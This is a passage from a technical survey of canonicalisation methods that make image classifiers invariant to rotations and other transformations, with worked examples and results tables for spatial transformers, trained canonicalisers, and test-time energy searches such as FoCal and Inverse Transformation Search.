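The sampler makes it possible to train the localisation network from class labels alone, without recording the angle of any image. Suppose $Ap$ falls at column 3.25 and row 5.5. Bilinear interpolation mixes columns 3 and 4 with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and rows 5 and 6 with equal weights. If the point moves slightly to the right, the colour changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two columns. The classification error therefore has a derivative with respect to each of the six numbers, and so with respect to the localisation network's weights.

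Jaderberg and colleagues trained the module and the classifier together, from scratch, on distorted MNIST digits. With the module, a convolutional network's error on rotated digits fell from 1.2% to 0.7%. On digits they also shifted and scaled, a fully connected network's error fell from 5.2% to 0.8%. The networks with and without the module had the same number of parameters.

This design doesn't guarantee that the localisation network is equivariant, so the invariance proof doesn't apply. If the network outputs the identity for an upright dog, it should output a 90-degree turn for the same dog on its side, but it might output 70 degrees, and the classifier would then receive a dog tilted by 20. Training reduces such errors only for the transformations in the training set, and only as far as they affect the predicted labels. If the training images are tilted by at most 30 degrees, training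 doesn't constrain the network's output for a dog turned by 120. Kaba and colleagues therefore class spatial transformers with regularisers, which encourage invariance without ensuring it.

Schmidt and Stober (2022), in *Learning Continuous Rotation Canonicalization with Radial Beam Sampling*, also describe spatial transformers as limited to small perturbations. They instead train a network to predict the rotation angle directly, which needs no manual labelling because the program rotates the images itself. The method samples the image along lines that radiate from the centre, like spokes. Rotating the image by the angle between two neighbouring spokes moves each spoke's contents to the next one, and the network estimates the angle from the resulting sequence. It needs no classifier during training and can go in front of any frozen one. However, its last stage processes the spokes in a fixed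 order and isn't equivariant, so the predicted angle is only an estimate.

Jaderberg and colleagues also allowed the module to warp a classifier's internal feature maps, where richer features might make the pose easier to judge. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*, proved that warping feature maps can't in general align the features of a transformed image with those of the original. For example, if a network has one map for vertical edges and another for horizontal ones, a quarter-turn of the image moves the edges to new positions and also from one map to the other. Warping the maps corrects only the positions. Finnveden and colleagues also found that localisation networks became hard to train as they grew deeper, unless they shared weights with the classifier.

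### An equivariant network that outputs the group element

Kaba and colleagues repair the missing guarantee by making the predictor itself equivariant. They call this the direct approach. For quarter-turns it works as follows:

1. The first layer compares the image with filters as large as the image itself, each in all four orientations.
2. Two further layers process the results and keep the four orientations separate, treating each in the same way.
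3. The network averages over positions, which leaves one score for each of $e$, $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$.
4. The program selects the transformation with the best score and undoes it.

A quarter-turn of the input moves every score one place along, as with the equivariant architectures in the first section. Suppose the upright dog $x$ gets scores of 0.3, 1.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the network picks the highest. The table shows what happens when the dog is rotated.

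| Input | Score of $e$ | Score of $r$ | Score of $r^2$ | Score of $r^3$ | Selected | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.3 | **1.9** | 0.8 | 0.5 | $r$ | $r^3 \cdot x$ |
| $r \cdot x$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | **1.9** | 0.8 | $r^2$ | $r^3 \cdot x$ |
| $r^2 \cdot x$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **1.9** | $r^3$ | $r^3 \cdot x$ |
| $r^3 \cdot x$ | **1.9** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $e$ | $r^3 \cdot x$ |

Predicting the transformation takes one run of the canonicaliser, whereas the energy search takes one for each candidate. The canonical form here is a dog on its side, which is as consistent a choice as an upright one.

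Selecting the best score is a discontinuous operation with no useful derivative. Kaba and colleagues therefore use the straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard selection when processing an image but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute to compute the weight updates.

The canonicaliser and a convolutional classifier, trained together from scratch on rotated handwritten digits, had an error of 2.41% with four rotations and 1.99% with 64. A fully equivariant network of similar size had an error of 2.28% with the same 64 rotations. The time per image stayed roughly constant as the number of rotations grew, because the canonicaliser is shallow.

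During joint training, the classifier is trained on many orientations because the canonicaliser is still changing, so the gain might come from accidental data augmentation. Kaba and colleagues tested this by fixing a trained canonicaliser and training a new classifier on its output. The error was 2.05%, almost as low as with joint training and well below the 3.30% of a classifier trained on randomly rotated digits. A canonicaliser with random, frozen weights gave 3.91%, although it is just as equivariant as a trained one. The choice of pose therefore affects accuracy even when the classifier can learn to fit it.

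### A pose the pretrained classifier doesn't know

A pretrained classifier is tuned to the poses in its training data. In 2023 Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, applied the direct approach to pretrained networks and found that the learned poses didn't suit them. On CIFAR-10, after training on class labels had converged, the canonical orientations were spread evenly over the full circle, although the researchers had expected them to be similar from image to image. Equivariance brings all rotated copies of one image to the same orientation, but it doesn't align different images with each other, and the class labels were too weak a training signal to do so. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the small fine-tuning dataset may be the cause.

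Their remedy, the canonicalisation prior, uses the fact that the images in the fine-tuning set are mostly upright already. The canonicaliser should therefore leave them alone. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_x(g)$, and the prior loss is the average over the training set of

$$-\log p_x(e).$$

This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between $p_x$ and a target distribution that puts all its probability on the identity. With the dog's scores above, $p_x(e)$ is 0.11 and the loss is 2.18. If training raised $p_x(e)$ to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.11. The canonicaliser needs no rotated training examples, because an equivariant network that selects $e$ for the upright dog must select $r$ for the dog after a quarter-turn.

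For continuous rotations by an angle $\theta$, the corresponding loss is proportional to $-\cos\theta$, so it is lowest when the network predicts no rotation. Mondal and colleagues found this loss hard to optimise on images, so they used discrete rotations in their image experiments.

In the classification experiments, they trained the canonicaliser and fine-tuned the classifier jointly, weighting the prior loss 100 times as heavily as the classification loss. The group was $C_8$, the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original test images, then the average accuracy over all eight rotations of those images. STL10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

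| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, ViT | STL10, ResNet50 | STL10, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and small tilts only | 97.0 / 57.8 | 98.1 / 63.6 | 85.8 / 44.9 | 87.9 / 55.9 | 98.3 / 73.9 | 98.3 / 76.7 |
| Rotated copies, any angle | 94.9 / 90.1 | 96.3 / 93.7 | 80.2 / 74.1 | 82.6 / 78.4 | 98.1 / 95.0 | 97.9 / 94.1 |
| Rotated copies, the eight test angles | 95.8 / 94.4 | 96.4 / 94.2 | 83.0 / 79.7 | 83.5 / 80.1 | 98.3 / 96.3 | 97.8 / 94.5 |
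| Canonicaliser without prior | 93.3 / 93.0 | 95.0 / 94.8 | 78.5 / 77.5 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 95.3 / 93.9 | 95.1 / 94.7 |
| Canonicaliser with prior | 96.2 / 95.3 | 96.1 / 95.1 | 83.4 / 82.1 | 84.3 / 83.6 | 97.0 / 96.4 | 96.2 / 95.7 |

The prior recovers much of the accuracy that the plain canonicaliser loses. The fairest comparison is with augmentation using the same eight angles. On rotated images, the canonicaliser is more accurate than augmentation by between 0.1 points (STL10, ResNet50) and 3.5 points (CIFAR-100, ViT). On upright STL10 images, augmentation is more accurate by more than a point with either network. The small remaining gaps between upright and rotated accuracy come from 45-degree rotations, which damage the pixels.

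Because these classifiers' weights could change during training, the table doesn't show how well the method works with fixed weights. Mondal and colleagues tested this on object segmentation, where a model outlines each object in a photograph. They froze two pretrained models, MaskRCNN and the much larger Segment Anything Model (SAM), and trained only a canonicaliser for quarter-turns. Using the prior loss alone avoided sending derivatives back through SAM's 641 million parameters. Without a canonicaliser, MaskRCNN's score, which measures how well its outlines match the true ones, was 45.6 on upright photographs but 27.7 averaged over the four orientations. With a canonicaliser of 1.9 million parameters, both scores were 44.5. With one of 0.2 million parameters, both were only 35.8, because the smaller network misclassified many upright photographs as rotated.

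The user has to choose the group of transformations before training. *CP$^2$* (2025) tested a wrong choice using *conformal prediction*, in which a model returns a set of labels with a stated chance of containing the right one. It reports little harm when the canonicaliser allowed for eight rotations and the data contained only four of them.

An independent test by Rahman and colleagues in 2026 gave less favourable results. They put a canonicaliser of this kind in front of fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers and rotated the test photographs by random angles from a range. The table gives the ViT's accuracy.

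| | Upright | Up to 15° | Up to 30° | Up to 45° | Up to 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT alone | 81.67 | 79.04 | 77.29 | 74.83 | 72.66 |
| ViT with canonicaliser | 76.51 | 75.91 | 75.81 | 76.01 | 75.92 |

The canonicaliser keeps accuracy steady across angles, as intended, but accuracy is high enough to justify using it only if large tilts are common. Rahman and colleagues, who were testing it as a rival to their own method, found that a ResNet-50 gained less than 0.1 points even over the widest range of angles. Their ResNet-50 also lost five points on upright CIFAR-10 images, whereas Mondal and colleagues' lost less than one, and neither group explains the difference. Predictions still varied somewhat with the angle. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to corners leaving the frame, since the missing pixels can change the canonicaliser's choice of correction.

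Mondal and colleagues consider it an important limitation that the method depends on an equivariant network, because this restricts the transformations it can handle. Such networks are standard for rotations but much harder to build for the full affine group, which has its own section.

### Scoring each rotated copy with an ordinary network

*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (Panigrahi and Mondal, 2024) replaces the equivariant network with an ordinary one. The canonicaliser uses this network to score every rotated copy of the image and keeps the copy with the highest score. This is the energy search of the previous section with a trained network supplying the energy, so the network can have any architecture.

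The network outputs a vector of 128 numbers for each copy, and the copy's score is the dot product of that vector with a fixed random reference vector. Training adds two losses to the classification loss. The prior loss, as before, raises the probability of the untouched image. The other loss lowers the dot products between the vectors of different copies. Without it, the network might give all the copies nearly the same vector, which would make the choice between them arbitrary.

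The canonicaliser can have any architecture, so it can start from pretrained weights. Panigrahi and Mondal used a small pretrained ResNet and fine-tuned the classifier along with it. They used the group of four rotations by multiples of 90°, so the rotated scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Each cell again gives upright accuracy, then average accuracy over the group.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, ViT | STL10, ResNet50 | STL10, ViT |
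|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.33 / 69.72 | 98.13 / 68.98 | 98.30 / 88.61 | 98.31 / 78.63 |
| Copies at the four test angles | 95.76 / 94.77 | 96.61 / 95.60 | 98.20 / 95.84 | 97.69 / 95.79 |
| Equivariant canonicaliser with prior | 96.19 / 96.18 | 96.14 / 96.12 | 97.01 / 96.98 | 96.15 / 96.15 |
| Ordinary network scoring each copy | 97.16 / 97.16 | 96.96 / 96.96 | 98.04 / 98.04 | 97.32 / 97.32 |

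Upright and rotated accuracy are identical in the last row, as the algebra implies for exact quarter-turns. The scoring network beats the equivariant canonicaliser by 0.8 to 1.2 points. Panigrahi and Mondal attribute this gap to its pretrained weights, which the equivariant network lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

They also tested frozen segmentation models. MaskRCNN scored 48.0 in every orientation with the scoring network in front of it, against 48.2 on upright photographs without it. SAM scored 62.3 on upright photographs with or without the network, and kept that score when they were turned. The scoring network added 7.1% to MaskRCNN's running time and 1.3% to SAM's, while the equivariant canonicaliser added 13.7% and 4.0%. Four runs of a plain network evidently took less time than one run of an equivariant network. The number of runs grows with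 the group, however, so a predictor that needs only one run has a greater advantage with larger groups. Some of the searches in the next section match these networks without any training.

### Training sets that lack a common pose

The prior loss assumes that the training images are already aligned. This is nearly true for photographs of dogs, but people photograph insects from above at any angle. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, write that the canonicaliser may memorise images that deviate from the main pose as exceptions if there are few of them, and may fail to learn any consistent pose if there are many.

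The method straightens the training set while the canonicaliser learns from it. Every $N$ epochs (passes through the data), it applies the canonicaliser's own correction to the fraction $\alpha$ of images with the highest loss and puts the corrected versions back in the training set. It stores each image's accumulated transformation as a matrix and applies that matrix to the original image, so blur doesn't build up over repeated corrections. The best settings were $N = 5$ and $\alpha = 1\%$.

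Schmidt and Stober prove a convergence result for the variance of the poses, $\sigma_t^2$, after $t$ updates. If each update reduces the variance of the selected images to a fraction $\beta < 1$ of the variance of the whole set, then

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \big(1 - \alpha(1 - \beta)\big)\,\sigma_t^2,$$

and the variance shrinks exponentially towards zero. The theorem assumes that the poses cluster around a single direction and that the corrections have no systematic bias. It also takes for granted that the corrections help, since that is what $\beta < 1$ means.

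The variance can shrink slowly. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each update removes half a per cent of it, so the 20 updates in a 100-epoch run would remove about a tenth. The decline may be faster in practice, because the formula assumes that the selected images are typical, while the program selects the ones it fits worst.

They trained a Swin-Base classifier (a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet) end to end with the canonicaliser, so the classifier was not frozen. They used two datasets: NABirds, with 23,929 photographs in 555 classes, and EU-Moths, with 1,650 photographs in 200 classes. On rotated birds, the method clearly beat the ordinary prior and matched augmentation, although the program altered only 1.2% of the training photographs in a run with continuous rotations. On upright birds, it matched or slightly trailed both augmentation and the plain classifier.

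On moths that Schmidt and Stober rotated and rescaled, the method beat every other one tried except augmentation, which had the advantage of training on the test transformations. Its accuracy did not peak on the untransformed moths, which they take as a sign that the common pose had drifted away from the original one. The theorem rules out such drift by assuming that corrections are unbiased. Schmidt and Stober also expect the method to struggle on datasets whose poses are uniform or form several clusters. A collection of insects at truly random angles would be one such dataset.

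### Spatial transformers with bounded, probabilistic parameters

The most recent work returns to spatial transformers and accepts the lack of a guarantee in exchange for a wider range of transformations. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, which they revised in 2026, begin with a weakness of the original design. A localisation network that outputs six unrestricted numbers can squash the picture into a line, and the classifier then has nothing to learn from. They therefore split the affine matrix into simple factors,

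$$M = T\,F\,R\,H\,S,$$

for translation, reflection, rotation, shear and scaling, and predict each one separately within fixed limits. The scale factor, for example, is $s = 1 - 0.25\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\mu)$. The sigmoid function lies between 0 and 1, so whatever number $\mu$ the network produces, $s$ stays between 0.75 and 1. Rotation may take any angle. The module uses one scale factor for both directions, so it can't exactly undo a stretch along one axis, and it doesn't cover the whole affine group.

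The localisation network predicts a mean and a variance for each transformation parameter. At test time the program draws ten sets of these parameters, warps the image with each, and averages the classifier's predictions. The localisation network shares the classifier's early layers, as Finnveden and colleagues recommended for convolutional networks, and it adds about 2% to the number of trainable parameters.

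Schmidt and colleagues tested the module on EU-Moths and on a set of 1,445 Ecuadorian moths in 675 classes. They froze the first half of a Swin-Base classifier's parameters and fine-tuned the rest. One version of the module draws its parameters from a Gaussian distribution, and the other from an earlier, heavier-tailed model that uses a Gamma distribution.

| Method | EU moths, original (%) | EU moths, rotated and scaled (%) | Ecuador moths, original (%) | Ecuador moths, rotated and scaled (%) |
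|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96.3 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 62.8 |
| Trained with distorted copies | 97.1 | 95.1 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Continuous-rotation canonicaliser with prior | 96.2 | 90.2 | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| Original spatial transformer | 95.8 | 94.9 | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| New module, Gaussian | 96.9 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| New module, Gamma | 96.9 | 96.7 | 74.4 | 73.0 |

The canonicaliser with a prior did worse than no canonicaliser. It corrected only rotations, so it was at a disadvantage on rescaled moths, but it also lost six points on the original Ecuadorian ones. The spatial transformers were trained on distorted copies of the photographs. Schmidt and colleagues say this was necessary because the originals vary so little in angle and size. The test distortions were of the same kind, so the results are evidence of accuracy on familiar transformations but do not address the old problem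 of unseen ones.

Across twelve collections of medical images, again with a partly frozen classifier, the Gamma version raised accuracy on six and lowered it on six. On a small set of breast ultrasound images, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.7%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it rose from 88.1% to 93.2%, although nearly all the patients in them are upright. Schmidt and colleagues noticed that the module often made almost the same correction for every image, a failure called mode collapse. Where that happens, correcting individual poses can't explain any gain in accuracy.

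Their experiment on handwritten digits gives cleaner evidence, because they kept the whole classifier frozen, trained only the module, and used rotation as the only transformation. They trained the module for 25 epochs on digits rotated through the full circle. The classifier, a ViT, scored 98.87% on upright digits and 52.95% on rotated ones. Adding the module raised accuracy on rotated digits to 96.10% and lowered it on upright ones by about two points. For the typical digit class, the module corrected 95.6% of the classifier's errors, and in every class it introduced errors on no more than 9% of the images the classifier had got right.

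## Searching at test time for the most familiar version of an image

An energy search doesn't need a specially trained canonicaliser if an existing network can score how familiar an image looks. As proved earlier, an exact search over a whole group gives invariance with any score, but accuracy depends on which version of the image scores best.

### The classifier's own outputs as an energy

The cheapest source of a score is the base classifier. Its last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$. The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

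$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The usual energy is the negative logarithm of the denominator:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}.$$

Singhal and colleagues take the justification from earlier work by Will Grathwohl and others, who treat any classifier as a model of how probable images are. They assume that $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to the joint probability of the image $x$ and the class $i$. Dividing $e^{f_i(x)}$ by its sum over classes gives the softmax, so the assumption is consistent with the classifier's predictions. The sum is proportional to the probability of the image, so its negative logarithm is lower for more probable images.

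Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 5, 1 and 0 for the upright dog, and 2, 1 and 0 for the sideways dog. The energies are −5.02 and −2.41, so the search picks the upright dog. Adding 3 to every logit of the sideways dog leaves its probabilities at 67%, 24% and 9%, because the softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits. But its energy drops to −5.41, so the search now picks the sideways dog, although the classifier's top probability is much higher for the upright dog, at 98%.

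Standard training only compares the predicted probabilities with the correct labels, so it doesn't determine that constant. Familiar images still tend to produce larger logits, which is why engineers use this energy to detect out-of-distribution inputs. But training doesn't ensure that the upright version of a given image has the lowest energy in its orbit.

The classifier can also be confident about the wrong version of an image. An upside-down 9 looks like a good 6. If the search is allowed to stretch and shear the image, it can squash a handwritten 3 into a vertical bar, which a digit classifier may confidently label a 1. Allowing more extreme transformations creates more opportunities for such errors.

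Experiments on MNIST by Lindner and colleagues support this. Limiting scale and shear helped when they searched over affine transformations. When they raised the number of candidates from 60 to 480, the limits made little difference with a score based on distances to training images, but still made a large difference with the logit energy. They infer that the logit energy probably doesn't rise reliably as distortions become extreme. In another test with the logit energy, a search range wide enough to undo every distortion in the test set did worse than a range with less scaling and shearing. The narrower range left some digits partly distorted, but it gave the search fewer misleading candidates to choose from.

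### Inverse Transformation Search

Inverse Transformation Search, which Schmidt and Stober introduced in 2024, uses the classifier's energy but changes both how the program scores candidates and how it finds them. It arranges the possible corrections in a tree, with one type of transformation at each level:

1. The program turns the image to a set of angles and scores each result.
2. It keeps several of the best angles as separate hypotheses.
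3. For each hypothesis, it tries a set of scales, and then a set of shears.
4. It passes the best image found on any branch to the classifier.

With 17 angles, 17 scales and 17 shears, an exhaustive search would score $17^3 = 4{,}913$ images. The tree search keeps three angles and refines each one separately, so it scores only $17 + 3 \times 17 + 3 \times 17 = 119$ images.

Schmidt and Stober rank the candidates by the smoothed curvature of the energy, which measures how sharply the energy bends at a candidate compared with its neighbours. For equally spaced angles, the curvature at angle $i$ is roughly

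$$E_{i-1} - 2E_i + E_{i+1}.$$

Suppose the energies at three neighbouring angles are −8.0, −8.1 and −8.0. The middle energy is low, but its neighbours are almost as low, so its curvature is only 0.2. Elsewhere on the circle the energies are −5.0, −7.5 and −5.0. The middle energy here is higher than any of the first three, but its curvature is 5.0, so this angle is chosen. A classifier that is mildly confident over a wide range of wrong angles therefore distorts this score less than it distorts the plain energy. Taking differences amplifies noise, which is why the curve is smoothed.

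The level-by-level search assumes that the transformations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Uniform scaling does commute with rotation about the same centre, but shear doesn't. With a quarter-turn $R$ and a shear $S$,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad RS = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad SR = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

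An angle that is correct after removing the shear may be wrong before removing it. Transformations that commute can also cause problems, because the energy may depend on them jointly. For example, if the dog is so small that the classifier can hardly make it out, the scores for different angles are a poor guide to which way up it is, yet the program has to choose the angles before it enlarges the picture. Keeping several hypotheses reduces this risk, since the correct angle only has to be among them. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless found this kind of search very sensitive to the order of the levels.

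Schmidt and Stober describe their transformations as belonging to the special linear group, but scaling does not belong to it. The special linear group contains the matrices with determinant 1, which preserve area, such as rotations and shears. Uniform scaling by a factor $s$ has determinant $s^2$, so enlarging a picture by 1.5 multiplies its area by 2.25. Rotations, shears and uniform scalings together generate the group of all linear maps with positive determinant, and adding reflections gives the whole of GL(2, ℝ). The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which never uses the determinant, but it matters for any claim about which group the classifier becomes invariant to.

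Schmidt and Stober tested the search on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a synthetic ImageNet test set. It beat the baselines they chose in every zero-shot test, where the classifier had not trained on the transformations. They removed the digit 9 from MNIST, so the MNIST results leave out the confusion between 6 and 9, the best-known case in which canonicalisation changes the label. They call the outcome pseudo-invariance, an apt term because the search covers a limited range and skips most of the candidates within it.

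### Energies from foundation models

The base classifier may be unreliable at identifying an image's orientation, especially if it is small or was trained on few images. FoCal, the method of Singhal and colleagues, computes its energy with two much larger networks trained on web images, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The base classifier can then be any network, because it isn't used to choose the canonical form.

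CLIP turns both images and pieces of text into vectors. Let $s_c(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the vector for the image and the vector for the name of class $c$. The energy is

$$E_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \alpha\, \underset{c}{\text{mean}}\; s_c(x) - \beta\, \max_c\; s_c(x),$$

where the user chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The energy is low when the image strongly resembles one class name without resembling them all. Suppose the upright dog has a similarity of 0.31 to "dog" and an average similarity of 0.15, while the sideways dog has 0.24 and 0.16. With both weights equal to 1, the energies are −0.16 and −0.08, and the upright dog wins. Equal weights also remove the problem of the arbitrary constant, since a number added to every similarity cancels.

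Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learned to remove noise from images. To score an image, the program mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture survives at noise level $t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ then estimates the noise, and the energy is its average squared error over $T$ noise levels:

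$$E_{\text{diff}}(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\, \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big\|^2.$$

The network has to learn what images usually look like to separate noise from them, so it tends to make smaller errors on familiar images. Singhal and colleagues found that five to ten noise levels were usually enough.

FoCal minimises a weighted sum of the two energies. Singhal and colleagues write that CLIP's part "focuses on semantics", while the diffusion part is a general measure of appearance. CLIP's part needs a list of class names, which is easy to supply for ImageNet but less obvious elsewhere. For street scenes, they used the single word "street". The diffusion part needs no names, but it uses random noise, so when candidates have nearly equal energies, two runs with fresh noise may give different results for the same picture.

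### Bayesian optimisation

For eight rotations, FoCal can score every candidate. With continuous transformations or several parameters it uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for minimising a function that is slow to evaluate. After each evaluation, the program fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the energy at every untried setting and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries the setting $t$ with the greatest expected improvement on the lowest energy so far:

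$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; E_{\text{best}} - E(t))\big].$$

Suppose the lowest energy so far is 1.2. The model predicts 1.1 at one angle, with almost no uncertainty, so the expected improvement there is 0.1. At another angle it predicts 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. That prediction is worse, but the true energy could be far lower, so the expected improvement is 0.27. The program therefore tries the second angle. This rule makes the search explore regions where the predictions are uncertain before it settles on one.

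Singhal and colleagues report that the search typically finds a good solution in 50 to 100 evaluations. The approach raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.9% on colour shifts, which have two parameters, and 4.1% on changes of contrast. Methods trained specifically to correct colours still did better.

### FoCal against trained canonicalisers

The most informative test of FoCal on rotations compares it with the trained canonicaliser of Mondal and colleagues, described in the previous section. Singhal and colleagues used the same eight rotations and three datasets, and the ResNet50 and ViT classifiers that Mondal and colleagues had trained. FoCal matched or beat the trained canonicaliser in all six combinations of dataset and classifier.

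This result is stronger because Mondal and colleagues had trained the classifiers jointly with the rival canonicaliser, which would have had an advantage if the classifiers had adjusted to its outputs. However, eight candidates can be searched exhaustively, so the comparison tests the energy but not how well Bayesian optimisation works.

On ImageNet photographs with CLIP as the classifier, FoCal's advantage over the best trained canonicaliser for each architecture grew to as much as 11%. Singhal and colleagues chose the best by trying each canonicaliser on these photographs. None had been trained on ImageNet, so the gap measures how badly a canonicaliser trained on small datasets transfers to a large one, not how FoCal would compare with a canonicaliser trained on ImageNet.

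The results were closer for segmentation. When the Segment Anything Model outlined the objects, FoCal and a canonicaliser that Mondal and colleagues had trained for that model both scored 65.9. FoCal picked the correct rotation 2.1% more often, but this evidently didn't improve the outlines.

Searching at test time avoids the training but requires extra computation for every image. The computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, since each one has to pass through CLIP and, several times, through Stable Diffusion. With a small classifier, choosing the orientation can take far more computation than recognising the object. Singhal and colleagues name speed as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the user has to decide which transformations to search over, because the method can't detect whether a picture is rotated, discoloured or both.

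### Out-of-distribution scores as energies

In June 2026, Lindner and colleagues returned to scores computed from the base classifier, which need no extra networks. They observed that a canonicaliser's energy and an out-of-distribution detector's score serve almost the same purpose, since both should be low for images like the training data. Any of the many detectors that researchers have proposed can serve as an energy, and they compared about twenty.

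| Family | What the score measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-based | How confident or how spread out the class predictions are | Logit energy, highest softmax probability, entropy |
| Activation reshaping | The same, after clipping or removing some of the network's activations or weights | ReAct, DICE, ASH |
| Prototype-based | Distance from the image's features to the average features of a class | Mahalanobis distance |
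| Nearest-neighbour | Distance from the image's features to those of individual training images | kNN, per-class kNN |

The features are the numbers that an internal layer of the classifier computes for an image. For a nearest-neighbour score, the program first runs the training images through the classifier and stores their features. To score a candidate, it computes the candidate's features $\phi(x)$ and averages the distance $d$ to the $k$ closest stored vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$:

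$$E(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(\phi(x), z_i\big).$$

The per-class version considers only training images of the class that the classifier predicts for the candidate.

The comparison covered handwritten digits from MNIST, handwritten letters and digits from EMNIST, the TU Berlin collection of sketches, and ModelNet10, a set of three-dimensional shapes. Nearest-neighbour scores did best overall, and prototype scores also beat logit-based ones. However, the best score differed by dataset. Activation reshaping improved little on plain logits.

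Distance and confidence can disagree. Suppose a classifier represents each image with two features, and its "dog" logit is five times the first feature and its "cat" logit is five times the second. The training dogs cluster around (1, 0). An upright dog at (1, 0) has logits of 5 and 0 and an energy of −5.01. A badly stretched version lands at (3, 2), where no training image lies, and has logits of 15 and 10 and an energy of −15.01. Minimising the logit energy therefore selects the stretched dog. A nearest-neighbour score selects the upright dog, whose distance from the centre of the cluster is 0, compared with 2.8 for the stretched one. Logits measure how far an image lies on one side of a boundary between classes, and an image can be far on the "dog" side without resembling any training dog.

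Distances between features from a classifier's deeper layers may miss differences in pose, because those layers discard whatever doesn't help to separate the classes. Lindner and colleagues tested this on EMNIST by training separate networks to predict whether the classifier would label an image correctly. Networks that received features from later layers produced worse canonical forms than networks that received the image itself. There may therefore be a limit to how well any score computed from late features can work.

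The per-class score can also jump, because the predicted class may change as the program turns an image, and the score then measures distance to a different set of training images. Lindner and colleagues plotted several scores for one EMNIST character over a range of rotations and shears and found many local minima, where a search that only moves downhill would get stuck.

### Nine ways to search

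The same study compared nine search algorithms, each with a budget of 60 evaluations per image. A forward pass through the classifier counted as one evaluation, and a forward and backward pass to obtain a gradient counted as two.

Random search with local refinement performed best overall. It first tries settings from a Sobol sequence, which covers the permitted range more evenly than independent random draws, and then improves the best of them by gradient descent. When Lindner and colleagues tuned the scores, the search tried 46 settings and took three gradient steps from each of the best two.

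Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on transformed images, averaged over three energies, followed by the distance from the lowest energy that any method found, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The study's headings for MNIST and EMNIST appear to be swapped, because as printed, the accuracy on EMNIST is higher than that of a classifier retrained on distorted characters. The table here orders the two columns to fit the study's other figures.

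| Search | MNIST | EMNIST | ModelNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from several starts | 85.6 / 0.42 | 54.0 / 0.57 | 39.6 / 0.55 |
| Inverse Transformation Search | 83.6 / 0.34 | 55.7 / 0.44 | 39.2 / 0.59 |
| Simulated annealing | 85.0 / 0.47 | 56.3 / 0.56 | 40.2 / 0.54 |
| Random search | 87.0 / 0.46 | 57.4 / 0.56 | 40.3 / 0.53 |
| Random search with local refinement | 88.0 / 0.27 | 59.9 / 0.36 | 41.9 / 0.44 |
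| Weighted coordinate descent, even spacing | 83.0 / 0.22 | 57.0 / 0.30 | 40.2 / 0.48 |

Simulated annealing moves between neighbouring settings and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local minimum. Coordinate descent adjusts one type of transformation at a time, much as Inverse Transformation Search does, but without keeping several hypotheses. Its weighted version tries more values for the first type than for the others.

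On both handwriting datasets, weighted coordinate descent found lower energies than refined random search but gave lower accuracy, so the energy is evidently an imperfect guide to the correct pose. The classifier evidently gets some of the lowest-energy versions of an image wrong, and a more efficient search finds those versions more often, so a better optimiser can't make up for the flaws in the energy.

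Coordinate descent is very sensitive to the order of the transformations. The order can also affect random search, because the program uses it to generate the samples. Random search needs enough samples to cover the space, and coordinate descent sometimes did better with fewer than about 30 evaluations. On the TU Berlin sketches, coordinate descent beat random search at every number of evaluations. Plain random search reached 21.1%, Inverse Transformation Search 25.3%, and weighted coordinate descent 28.7%. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a fixed order of transformations can steer a search towards images that the classifier recognises. They didn't try gradients on the sketches, because that classifier processes pen strokes one after another and gradients through it take a lot of computation.

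### Rotated objects in photographs

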